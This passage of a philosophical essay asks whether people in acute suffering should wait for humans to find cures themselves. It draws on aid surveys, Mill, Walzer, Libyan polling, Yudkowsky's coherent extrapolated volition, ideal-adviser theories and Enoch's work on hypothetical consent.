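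Afrobarometer's *Africans prefer self-reliant development* (2021) found that 65% of Africans wanted their countries to pay for development from their own resources. This was the majority view in every country surveyed except Cabo Verde, Ethiopia, Angola and Mauritius. But the alternative in the question was a foreign loan. IHSN, a catalogue of household surveys, reproduces the wording, which asks people to choose between financing development themselves, even if they pay more taxes, and borrowing, even if their country gets deeper into debt. People could sensibly refuse a loan and still want a free vaccine, so the poll doesn't show that they would turn down free help.

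Ground Truth Solutions' *What crisis affected communities need from a humanitarian reset* (2025) comes closer to the people who need aid most. It draws on more than 34,000 conversations with people in crisis in 12 countries, held over two years. The organisation concludes that people want more support for what communities do themselves and for their long-term plans. It also finds that aid isn't reaching the right people "in sufficient amounts", whereas *Time to Listen* reports complaints about excess. Many of these conversations must have taken place before the cuts, so they are better evidence of what people wanted from aid than of how they felt when it stopped.

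Stopping aid suddenly can also make people less self-reliant. In February 2025, the Refugee Self-Reliance Initiative surveyed organisations that help refugees to support themselves, and reported that the American funding freeze had interrupted that work. These organisations had an interest in the money, but a refugee halfway through a training course could lose the chance to earn a living if someone stopped the aid to make her independent.

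### Must a people free itself?

The argument for leaving people to end their suffering by their own efforts is much stronger when the suffering comes from a tyrant. John Stuart Mill made this argument in *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859). He says a free country usually shouldn't send its army to help another people overthrow their own government, because the freedom wouldn't last. If people don't care enough about freedom to fight for it, a new ruler will soon take it away from them. Mill thinks they are most likely to develop the necessary courage and public spirit in an "arduous struggle to become free by their own efforts".

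Mill's main claim is that outside help would fail, although he sounds like a defender of human challenge. If outsiders could give people lasting freedom, he would lose most of his reason for withholding help. Medicine doesn't depend on the patient's character in this way, so penicillin works just as well for someone who did nothing to discover it.

Like King's campaign, the struggle Mill describes is fought by the people it would free. The woman with the nerve disease would have no such struggle to join unless she were a neurologist.

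*Time to Listen* gives some evidence for Mill's worry. A consultant in the Solomon Islands told its interviewers that foreign forces had restored order after a period of violence, but that people then stopped trying to deal with the violence themselves. The country was still trying to recover from this. Yet the same consultant said that everyone was glad the foreigners had come.

Mill allows exceptions. If a foreign power is propping up the tyrant, as Russia did when it helped Austria crush the Hungarian revolt in 1849, another country may help the rebels, because a people can be ready for freedom and still be unable to defeat two armies. He also thinks outsiders may step in to end a long civil war that neither side can win. More disturbingly, he didn't think his rule protected peoples he called barbarians. Mill worked for the East India Company for 35 years and defended British rule in India.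 He wanted Europeans to win their own freedom while British officials decided what was good for Indians. This doesn't refute his argument, but it shows how easily someone who praises self-reliance can make an exception when it suits him.

The political philosopher Michael Walzer defended a version of Mill's view in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He sees self-determination as a people's right to try to become free by their own efforts, which they have even if they fail, so his version depends less on whether outside help would work. He accepts intervention to help a people fighting for independence, to balance another country's intervention in a civil war, and to stop massacre or enslavement. In cases of massacre or enslavement, he thinks talk of an arduous struggle is "cynical and irrelevant". One of his examples is India's invasion of East Pakistan in 1971, which stopped the Pakistani army's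 mass killing of Bengalis.

Like Yudkowsky's exemption for cancer, Walzer's exception leaves out some people in acute suffering. A government that tortures a few hundred dissidents each year may not be committing a massacre, but each of those dissidents suffers acutely. The philosopher David Luban objected that Walzer was too ready to treat a government and its people as one community. A prisoner might well agree, since her torturer belongs to the community whose self-determination Walzer defends.

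Walzer replied to his critics in *The Moral Standing of States* (1980) with an example that is very close to a safe, free cure. He imagines that Sweden has a chemical that, if put in Algeria's water supply, would turn all Algerians into Swedish-style social democrats, who would create a government that respected their rights. The chemical would also erase their own political and religious culture, though they wouldn't feel any loss. Walzer thinks Sweden shouldn't use it, even though it would work and nobody would die.

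This is a better argument for refusing effective help than anything in Mill, and it seems right. But the chemical is so objectionable because it would replace the Algerians' minds without asking them. A cure for nerve pain leaves the patient's beliefs alone and makes her more able to act on them, and she can turn it down. If the Algerians had asked for help with a cholera outbreak, it would be strange for Sweden to refuse on the grounds that they ought to discover antibiotics themselves.

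Military help also kills people, including some it is meant to save. Someone who opposes every foreign invasion for that reason doesn't have the same reason to oppose a safe drug.

### What Libyans thought of NATO's help

Mill and Walzer were writing about other people's struggles, but Gallup surveyed Libyans who had lived through their own. Libyans rose up against Muammar Gaddafi in February 2011, and NATO aircraft attacked his forces until he fell that autumn. Loschky reports in *Libyans Eye New Relations With the West* that 75% of those surveyed in spring 2012 had favoured NATO's intervention.

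Fewer people in neighbouring countries had favoured NATO's intervention in Libya: 33% in Tunisia, 14% in Algeria and 13% in Egypt. Tunisians and Egyptians had removed their own rulers without foreign armies and may have thought Libyans could do the same. They may also have had the invasion of Iraq in mind. Unlike Libyans, they would not have faced Gaddafi's army if NATO had stayed out.

Libyans wanted outsiders to help with some things but not to take over. Of those surveyed, 77% wanted the West to send experts on government and 61% wanted economic aid, but only 34% wanted it to support political groups. Nearly half considered Western forces a major threat to Libya's future. People who had started their own revolution apparently wanted help to win it and to build a state, and wanted to run their own politics afterwards. Mill would have admired their wish to govern themselves, and might have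 said they had already shown their willingness to fight.

Gallup's poll of 1,002 adults left out areas with about 20% of the population because they were too dangerous. It also missed people who had died in the fighting or fled the country, and some of Gaddafi's supporters may not have wanted to tell a stranger what they thought.

The poll's timing probably helped NATO as well. Late in 2012, 71% of Libyans thought their country was going in the right direction, according to Libya Business News' *Libyans optimistic about the way ahead* (2013). A second civil war began in 2014, and a poll that year might have found far more regret. In Iraq, more people told pollsters in early 2004 that the American-led invasion had been right than that it had been wrong, but by late summer 2007, after years of violence, a clear majority said it had been wrong.

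The 75% is evidence against the idea that people under attack would rather win alone just to have done it themselves, though we shouldn't read it as a lasting verdict on the intervention. Even Libyans who later regretted the intervention most likely did so because of the chaos that followed, not because NATO had made the revolution too easy.

### When giving people a part slows the help

Most of the people in these studies who wanted to do more for themselves could have received relief and still had a role in solving their problems. They asked for jobs, training, seeds, roads, and a say in decisions. An aid agency or an AI system could offer all of these without delaying relief. If an AI system designed a malaria vaccine, nurses in Kenya would still have to give the injections, and local leaders would have to persuade worried parents.

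Sometimes, though, people can play a larger part only if help comes more slowly. Suppose machines could deliver mosquito nets to every family in a refugee camp in one week, while training and employing two hundred refugees to do it would take four. The refugees might get much the same benefits as the workers in Hussam's experiment, and their families would respect them for it. But some children could catch malaria during the extra three weeks.

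The refugees might reasonably disagree. A father who hasn't worked for five years may want the job very much, and the delay is short. He also belongs to the community that would bear the risk, unlike a scientist who wants to keep studying a disease she doesn't have. But a child could be the one who gets malaria, and the father's pride in the work wouldn't entitle him to choose the delay for another family. Judging by what people told IDinsight, many parents in the camp would want the nets first.

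The agency could avoid most of the conflict by sending the machines with the nets this week and hiring the two hundred refugees for work that can wait, such as building a school. Some refugees might still feel that the machines had taken the more important job, which would be a real loss. The agency should probably ask them which later jobs they would find most worthwhile, and it can do that after their children have the nets.

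## Would an idealised version of the sufferer agree to wait?

Suppose someone explains the delay to the woman with the nerve disease, and she refuses to wait. A defender of delay can still argue that she would agree if she understood the matter better. Such arguments are sometimes sensible. Yudkowsky imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, when it's in box B. In one clear sense Fred wants box B, and a friend who gives him box A hasn't helped him much.

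The woman may be mistaken in asking for the cure, as Fred is in asking for box A. But Fred needs only one fact to see his mistake, and he would be grateful to hear it. It is hard to think of a fact that would make her prefer ten more years of pain, so the defender usually has to imagine that she has changed in other ways too.

### How would an AI work out what she would want?

In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. It would model people's minds, predict what they would want after certain improvements, and act where those wishes agree.

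The first improvement is more knowledge, as with Fred's boxes. The second is better thinking. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate arrangement of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler way after another week's thought. The third is that people become more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred wants to murder Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to stop hating people. The AI wouldn't count the murder as part of his volition. The fourth is that people "grow up farther together", influencing each other as they do in real life, because Yudkowsky doesn't want the AI to consult the person you would become alone in a padded cell.

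He then suggests three measures of how far to trust the prediction. Spread is how unpredictable the improved wish is. It would be large if the woman's choice to wait or not depended on which argument she heard first. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if she got one but would complain if she didn't. Distance is roughly how hard it would be to explain the improved wish to the woman as she is now. She would readily accept a short-distance wish once it was explained. A medium-distance wish might seem obvious to her only after a long education, and a long-distance one would be incomprehensible.

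If the woman has heard the case for waiting and still refuses, any wish to wait is at least at medium distance. Yudkowsky thinks people shouldn't go that far on a friend's behalf, because they are bad at it and too inclined to interfere in other people's lives in the name of helping them. If Fred says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky allows a few exceptions, such as between parents and children.

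A health ministry therefore can't use his theory to overrule her. An AI that could model her mind might have a better claim to know what she would want, but Yudkowsky says people shouldn't trust such a system until they have seen it work better than they do.

### Does disagreement leave her in pain?

Yudkowsky's paper requires less agreement to prevent something than to make it happen. He wants the AI to be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" If people's improved wishes are too chaotic to predict, the AI should leave the problem alone and call a programmer, or shut itself down.

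This could be bad for the woman, because the AI would have to act to cure her. If humanity's improved wishes conflict over whether it should, the AI does nothing, and she stays ill even though nobody agreed that she should wait.

One of Yudkowsky's examples seems to make things worse for the sufferer. Suppose our unimaginably distant future selves will probably place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. A defender of delay could similarly argue that our wiser descendants may treasure unsolved diseases as hard problems that nobody can replace, so the AI should be slow to eliminate them.

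But a delayed cheesecake, unlike a delayed cure, hurts no one. How the rule applies also depends on how we describe the choice. Curing her makes something happen, but it also prevents a narrow set of futures, those in which this disease goes on hurting people. Under the second description, relief needs less agreement, and her refusal to stay in pain is one of the objections the AI should listen for. Yudkowsky doesn't say which description is right.

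He does say that how strongly people feel matters, so a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a weak, muddled one held by 60%. People in severe pain have about the strongest preference anyone can have. If only 10,000 people have the disease, though, they would need many healthy people to agree with them.

They would probably get that support. Yudkowsky guesses that the more obviously people need help, the more likely their improved wishes are to agree. He suggests it might be enough for the AI to be 99% confident that 78% to 82% of people would support a measure. Severe daily pain looks like an easy case by this standard, but people might well disagree about a bad back or a dull job.

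Later in the paper, he also leaves open whether people would want to add the rule that makes preventing things easier than doing them, and he worries that it could make the system too hard to improve. So if the rule applied as he first states it, disagreement would leave sufferers waiting, but he isn't committed to that rule.

### What would a better-informed self advise?

Long before Yudkowsky, philosophers used thought experiments to consider what people would want if they knew more. Loeb (1995) describes the ideas behind these theories as being that a person's good must have something to do with what motivates her, and that her motives are better guides when she knows the facts. For example, someone who wants to drink from a glass because she thinks it contains water wouldn't want to if she knew it contained bleach.

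But a fully informed person has different needs from ours. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, a LessWrong essay co-written by crazy88, gives the example of someone who wants to see a film. She should look up the start time, but a version of her who already knew everything wouldn't want to. So several philosophers ask what the informed self would advise the actual self to do. In 1986 Peter Railton identified a person's good with "what he would want himself to want" if he were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning.

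These are called ideal-adviser theories. They ask what an improved version of the woman would want for the woman in pain, rather than for herself, because the improved version might have no pain and no use for a cure.

crazy88's essay summarises several problems that David Sobel raised for such theories in 1994. One is that a person's values change over her life, so she has many possible advisers. The improved version of her in year one may disagree with the improved version of her in year eleven. A defender of delay would prefer to consult the second, who may have accepted the wait, but choosing her for that reason would be cheating.

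Sobel also asks how an adviser could compare lives if she must experience each one to understand it. She might live through them in turn, forgetting each before the next, and get all her memories back at the end. But by then she would be very different from the person who lived any of those lives, and might misjudge them. The process might also drive her insane, which seems a real danger if some of the lives contain decades of agony.

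His last objection is that an adviser who has known a nearly perfect life might think her actual self would be better off dead. One reader replied under the essay that she should instead advise raising her actual self to her own level. That seems right, and it weakens the case for delay, because such an adviser would presumably start by recommending the cure.

Rosati (1995) doubts that the adviser has any authority over the person she advises. Rosati's first argument, according to a review by Norlin (1995), is that a person's good has to connect with what she cares about, and an adviser who understands everything may have come to care about other things. If the improved woman has acquired a passion for the history of neurology, the actual woman can reasonably say she doesn't share it. Rosati also argues that nobody could fully appreciate two very different lives and still have a personality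 of her own from which to choose between them. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine.

Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati by counting a person's ideals among her present motives. On this view, if the woman already wishes she were more generous, a more generous adviser needn't be a stranger to her. This is a fair reply, but it means a defender can't give the adviser a love of human self-reliance if the woman has never wanted to have one.

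Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, asks why we should idealise people at all. He argues that our reason for consulting an idealised version of a person has to fit our original reason for caring about the actual one. A thirsty man looks for water because it will quench his thirst, so water that would have been there in better conditions doesn't help him.

We might ask the woman because she knows what her pain is like. In that case, an adviser who has never felt it is a worse source. Or we might ask her because it's her life, and then the problem is that the adviser won't have to live through the ten years.

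In an earlier paper, Enoch compares idealising with checking that a watch works. We want a working watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the sufferer's good is likewise independent of her wishes, thinking clearly may help her see it. But most people who idealise wishes think the improved wishes are what make something good, as a passage quoted in *Against Utilitarianism* points out, and then it is less obvious what thinking clearly would help her see. This objection is weaker against Yudkowsky's proposal. As crazy88's essay explains, the AI uses improved wishes to find out what people value, and an imperfect method may be good enough for that.

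### Should the adviser feel the pain?

If the idealised sufferer is not in pain, she may judge the delay as a comfortable theorist would. The hot-cold empathy gap suggests that she could know every fact about the disease and still agree to far more of it than she would while she had it. But if she feels the pain fully, she may be unable to think about anything else, and a defender of delay can dismiss her refusal as panic.

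This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants an idealised patient to settle the question. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations these theories remove "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* describes a related problem in comparing different people's well-being. An observer can't really put herself in the place of someone with an attribute she couldn't acquire without ceasing to be who she is. Freedom from pain isn't usually essential to who someone is. But if a theory defines the adviser as calm and free of distress, she can't put herself in the patient's place without ceasing to be the adviser.

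One solution is to let the adviser feel the pain and then remember it calmly. Ordinary memory probably isn't good enough, because Read and Loewenstein found that people can remember being distressed without feeling the distress again. A perfect memory that brought back the distress would return her to the state the theory was meant to avoid.

The idealised sufferer could instead predict the pain without feeling it. A commenter who is evidently Yudkowsky suggests this under *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*. He says that if he became a heroin addict, he would think heroin was a wonderful idea, but he doesn't want his adviser to treat that future craving as a reason to give him heroin. So the adviser should know how strongly each future self would want things without wanting them herself.

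That works well for heroin because he rejects the craving now, while he is free of it. The woman doesn't reject her wish for relief on her good days. Her pain is also bad while it lasts, regardless of what she wants, and an adviser who ignored that because she couldn't feel the pain would miss the main fact. To take it into account, the adviser would have to decide how much the pain matters, which is what the defender and the patient disagree about.

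A third option is a kind of parliament, an idea of Bostrom's that crazy88's essay develops. An AI would simulate many versions of the person, from different times and different possible lives, and let them vote and trade with each other. The woman would not have to rely on a single adviser, and the versions of her in pain could speak for themselves.

Suppose a simple parliament has one member from each of the sufferer's next forty years, and human scientists find the cure in year ten. Ten members are in pain and thirty aren't, so the thirty could approve the wait by a simple majority. But the ten would trade away their votes on everything else to get the cure in year one, and the thirty would probably accept, since they would lose little from an early cure. If the parliament also included members from the life in which she got the cure immediately, they would have no attachment to the wait.

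The answer therefore depends a good deal on who chooses the members, and crazy88 admits that selection could go wrong. For instance, if most of a person's possible lives would drive her mad, drawing members at random would produce "a vote by the mad".

It may be best to consult both the comfortable adviser and the one in pain. If both choose the cure, we don't need to decide which is more reliable. Both could easily choose it, since Yudkowsky and Lederman are, as far as we know, comfortable theorists, and neither asks people like her to wait. If the advisers disagree, we can compare the possible mistakes. Wrongly curing her early would deprive scientists of one research problem, while wrongly making her wait would put her through 3,650 days of severe pain. We would need to be very confident in the comfortable adviser to risk the second mistake.

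### One patient and three improved versions

*On the limits of idealized values* mentions several ways to idealise a person, including full information, vivid imagination, the removal of biases and negotiation between different perspectives. A defender of delay has to say which he means, because each would give the woman different reasons to wait.

The first idealisation gives her all the facts and changes nothing else, so she is still in pain. She learns that the cure is safe and will be no better in ten years. She also learns what each day of the wait will be like and what the search will mean to the scientists. Some of this might move her, but she also learns that the scientists could find other problems they would enjoy almost as much. To choose to wait, she would have to care more about humans finding the cure than about ten years without pain. She would have to care that much already,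 since facts alone are unlikely to change her values. A few people may care that much.

The second version is calm. Rosati describes "ordinary optimal conditions" for judging one's own good, in which a person knows the available information and is free of emotional distress. Someone in severe pain every day may rarely be free of distress. If we counted only the judgements she made when she was, we would ignore most of what she says.

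The calm woman would agree to wait only if she found the coming pain acceptable, perhaps because she values endurance or hopes to grow through it. A doctor could come close to asking her in real life by numbing her nerves for an afternoon and putting the question to her while her head was clear and her memory of the pain was recent. She would be answering after some relief, which is easy to forget in a thought experiment. If she said yes, the doctor would have to let the pain return and keep the cure from her for ten years.

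The third version has grown wiser together with other people, through years of talking to scientists, other patients and people who feel useless because machines do everything. She may have become much less attached to her own comfort. To choose the wait, she would have to value the scientists' purpose, or humanity's self-reliance, above both her own relief and that of the other 9,999 patients. Her putting it above the other patients' relief is the hardest to believe, because someone wiser and kinder would surely think about them too.

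Yudkowsky's method makes everyone wiser, so we can't compare a saintly patient with researchers as they are now. If she offered to stay in pain for the sake of their work, they would presumably be horrified and refuse. Both sides would agree to the wait only if they all believed that a cure discovered by humans was worth ten years of her pain, even if it didn't improve the researchers' own lives. Some wise people may believe that, but we have no reason to think that becoming wiser would lead most people to.

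### When would she say yes?

The best case for answering yes involves milder suffering and a shorter wait. Imagine a man with a stiff knee who has known a research team for thirty years. He has given them blood samples and gone to their Christmas parties, and they are now six weeks from a cure. An AI could publish the cure this afternoon. He might gladly put up with the knee for another six weeks so that his friends could finish, and he would feel the achievement was partly his.

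Plenty of real people with knee pain would agree to wait, so we don't need to idealise the man with the knee. But his pain isn't acute suffering, so we can infer little from his answer about what the patient in acute suffering would say. As the pain gets worse and the wait gets longer, the defender of delay has to rely more on idealising the patient and less on views she would recognise as her own.

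Altruism is the most believable reason for someone in severe pain to agree to wait, since people do give up years of their lives for others. However, *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* warns that a person may prefer one life to another for moral reasons that have nothing to do with how well it goes for her. If a sufferer agrees to wait out of kindness, her agreement doesn't show that the wait is good for her, and those who impose it can't say that they are doing so for her sake.

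Pride in a shared achievement may also require less waiting than it seems. One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that an AI's solution would be a "gift" from outside humanity. He replied that humans would have built the AI, paid for it and intended it to fix things, so in a very abstract sense humanity would be solving its own problems. Many people will find that unsatisfying, because the owner of a chess computer can't take much credit for its games. But it could be enough for a patient who only wants to be proud of her species.

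### Can her yes bind anyone else?

Even if we somehow knew that an improved version of the woman would agree to wait, it isn't clear what that would permit. Enoch discusses a patient who arrives at hospital unconscious and needs a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need consent for one, but it seems relevant that she would have consented if she had been awake.

Critics of hypothetical consent say that it isn't consent. They also say it adds nothing to the case for treating an unconscious patient, because whatever would have made her agree, such as her wish to live, is already reason enough to treat her. Enoch thinks hypothetical consent can still matter. If the patient belongs to a religion that forbids transfusions, giving her one is at least more troubling, even though she is just as unconscious and would benefit just as much. This is because refusing transfusions is among her deep commitments,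 which matter even if the doctor doesn't share them.

He contrasts her with a patient who would refuse the transfusion only because he fears needles, and who sees that fear as something to overcome. A defender of delay might say that the woman's demand for relief is like that fear, since it comes from the pain and not from her. But the comparison holds only if she sees her demand that way herself. If she calmly endorses her wish for relief, it is much more like the religious patient's commitment. Doctors would also be overriding the frightened man to save his life, but overriding her to keep other people's work interesting.

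Enoch argues that we care about a person's agreement for two reasons. We don't want to treat her in ways that go against what she cares about most deeply, which he calls non-alienation. We also think some decisions are hers to make, which he calls sovereignty. In his example, his daughter won't pass him the salt because she is worried about his health. Salt isn't among his deep commitments, but it is his dinner, so she should pass it if he insists.

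Hypothetical consent can help with the first concern but not the second. If the decision belongs to the woman and she has refused, it makes no difference that she would have agreed under other conditions. Writing about politics, Enoch calls it "entirely ludicrous" to coerce someone and then claim that she is still free because the policy matches her deeper commitments.

A friend who would happily have lent you a book may still resent your taking it without asking. Similarly, the woman might have agreed to wait if asked, but be furious to discover that scientists had withheld the cure on the assumption that she would. Enoch suggests a useful question for such cases, which he applies to sex. We should ask what a person's ideal adviser would want for her, and also whether the adviser would still want it given that she has actually refused. An adviser who cares about her would have to be very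 sure of herself to want it despite that refusal.

Hypothetical consent matters most for patients who can't answer. Suppose one of the 10,000 patients is in a coma and spent her life arguing that people should never accept a cure from a machine. Her doctors would have some reason not to give her the cure, as with the unconscious religious patient. But her commitments aren't evidence of what the patient in the next bed would have wanted, and even if she had actually signed a form agreeing to wait, she couldn't have waived anyone else's claim to relief.

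Real agreement can be unreliable too. *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch, 2020) describes consent in its abstract as both "extremely important" and "often suspicious", partly because people adapt their preferences to what they can get. A patient who has been told for years that no relief is coming may agree to wait because she has stopped imagining anything else. That is a reason to offer her the cure and ask again, but it doesn't support replacing her answer with an imaginary patient's agreement.

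Yudkowsky disagrees with some of this, because his method could bind people who object. It acts on humanity's combined, improved wishes, and he admits that a large majority might vote against a minority's interests. He considered giving each person their own extrapolated wish instead, but he worried about infants, whose present minds may not contain any wish to grow up. He also argued that people can later move from a collective system to an individual one, but not back. When a reader said this made him uncomfortable, Yudkowsky replied that moral caution need not be comfortable.

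His argument is about where to start when nobody knows the right rules for a superintelligence. It doesn't show that a majority would be right to leave her in pain, and he says he would refuse to help people get some things even if they coherently wanted them. If the majority chose delay, Enoch's objection would still apply, because she would have had no say in a decision about her own body.

### What might she accept instead?

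An idealised sufferer might agree to arrangements that give scientists most of what they want. The most obvious is to relieve suffering first and leave open all the problems that aren't hurting anyone. She might even support public money for people to work on mathematics or the history of the stars without help from machines. She would give up very little, and she might enjoy following their progress once her suffering had eased enough for her to concentrate.

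A closer compromise would be for the AI to hand over the pills but withhold the explanation. She would get her cure this year, and scientists would still have to discover why it worked. Similarly, doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. Her one condition would be that the AI must reveal the explanation if anybody's health comes to depend on it, since doctors who don't understand a drug can miss its dangers.

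She might also accept relief that anyone may decline, which would protect a patient who wants only a cure that humans have discovered. An idealised sufferer who was unsure what she would want in year six should prefer this offer to a delay, because only the offer would let her choose between taking relief and refusing it.

A cure available to anyone ends the original search for everyone, so patients could preserve that search only if they all declined the cure. If 10,000 patients each had an independent 99.9% chance of agreeing to wait, the chance that all of them would agree would be about one in 22,000. Newly diagnosed patients would also have to agree.

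A defender can use this to argue for waiting, because a government can end a delay at any time but nobody can undiscover a cure. An idealised patient might therefore keep the problem until she was certain. This resembles Yudkowsky's reason for starting with a collective system, and it would be persuasive if waiting did her no harm. But she can't get back the days she spends in pain, and she may die before the government ends the delay. Scientists would also have many other problems to work on if hers were solved.

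Scientists could still do some of the searching even if patients got the AI's cure immediately. Those who want to find the cure themselves could agree not to read the AI's explanation, just as people who enjoy crosswords don't look at the answers. Patients who cared about human discovery could wait for the scientists' version while everyone else took the AI's pill. The scientists would lose the honour of being first, but they could have kept it only by withholding the pill from patients who wanted it.

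The woman might still want to help the scientists. She could offer to wait if a dose stays in the drawer beside her bed, so that she can stop waiting whenever the pain becomes too much. This generous offer would make the wait far easier to bear. But the scientists would then be searching for something they knew was in her drawer. If they would accept that, she could take the pill today and let them carry on.
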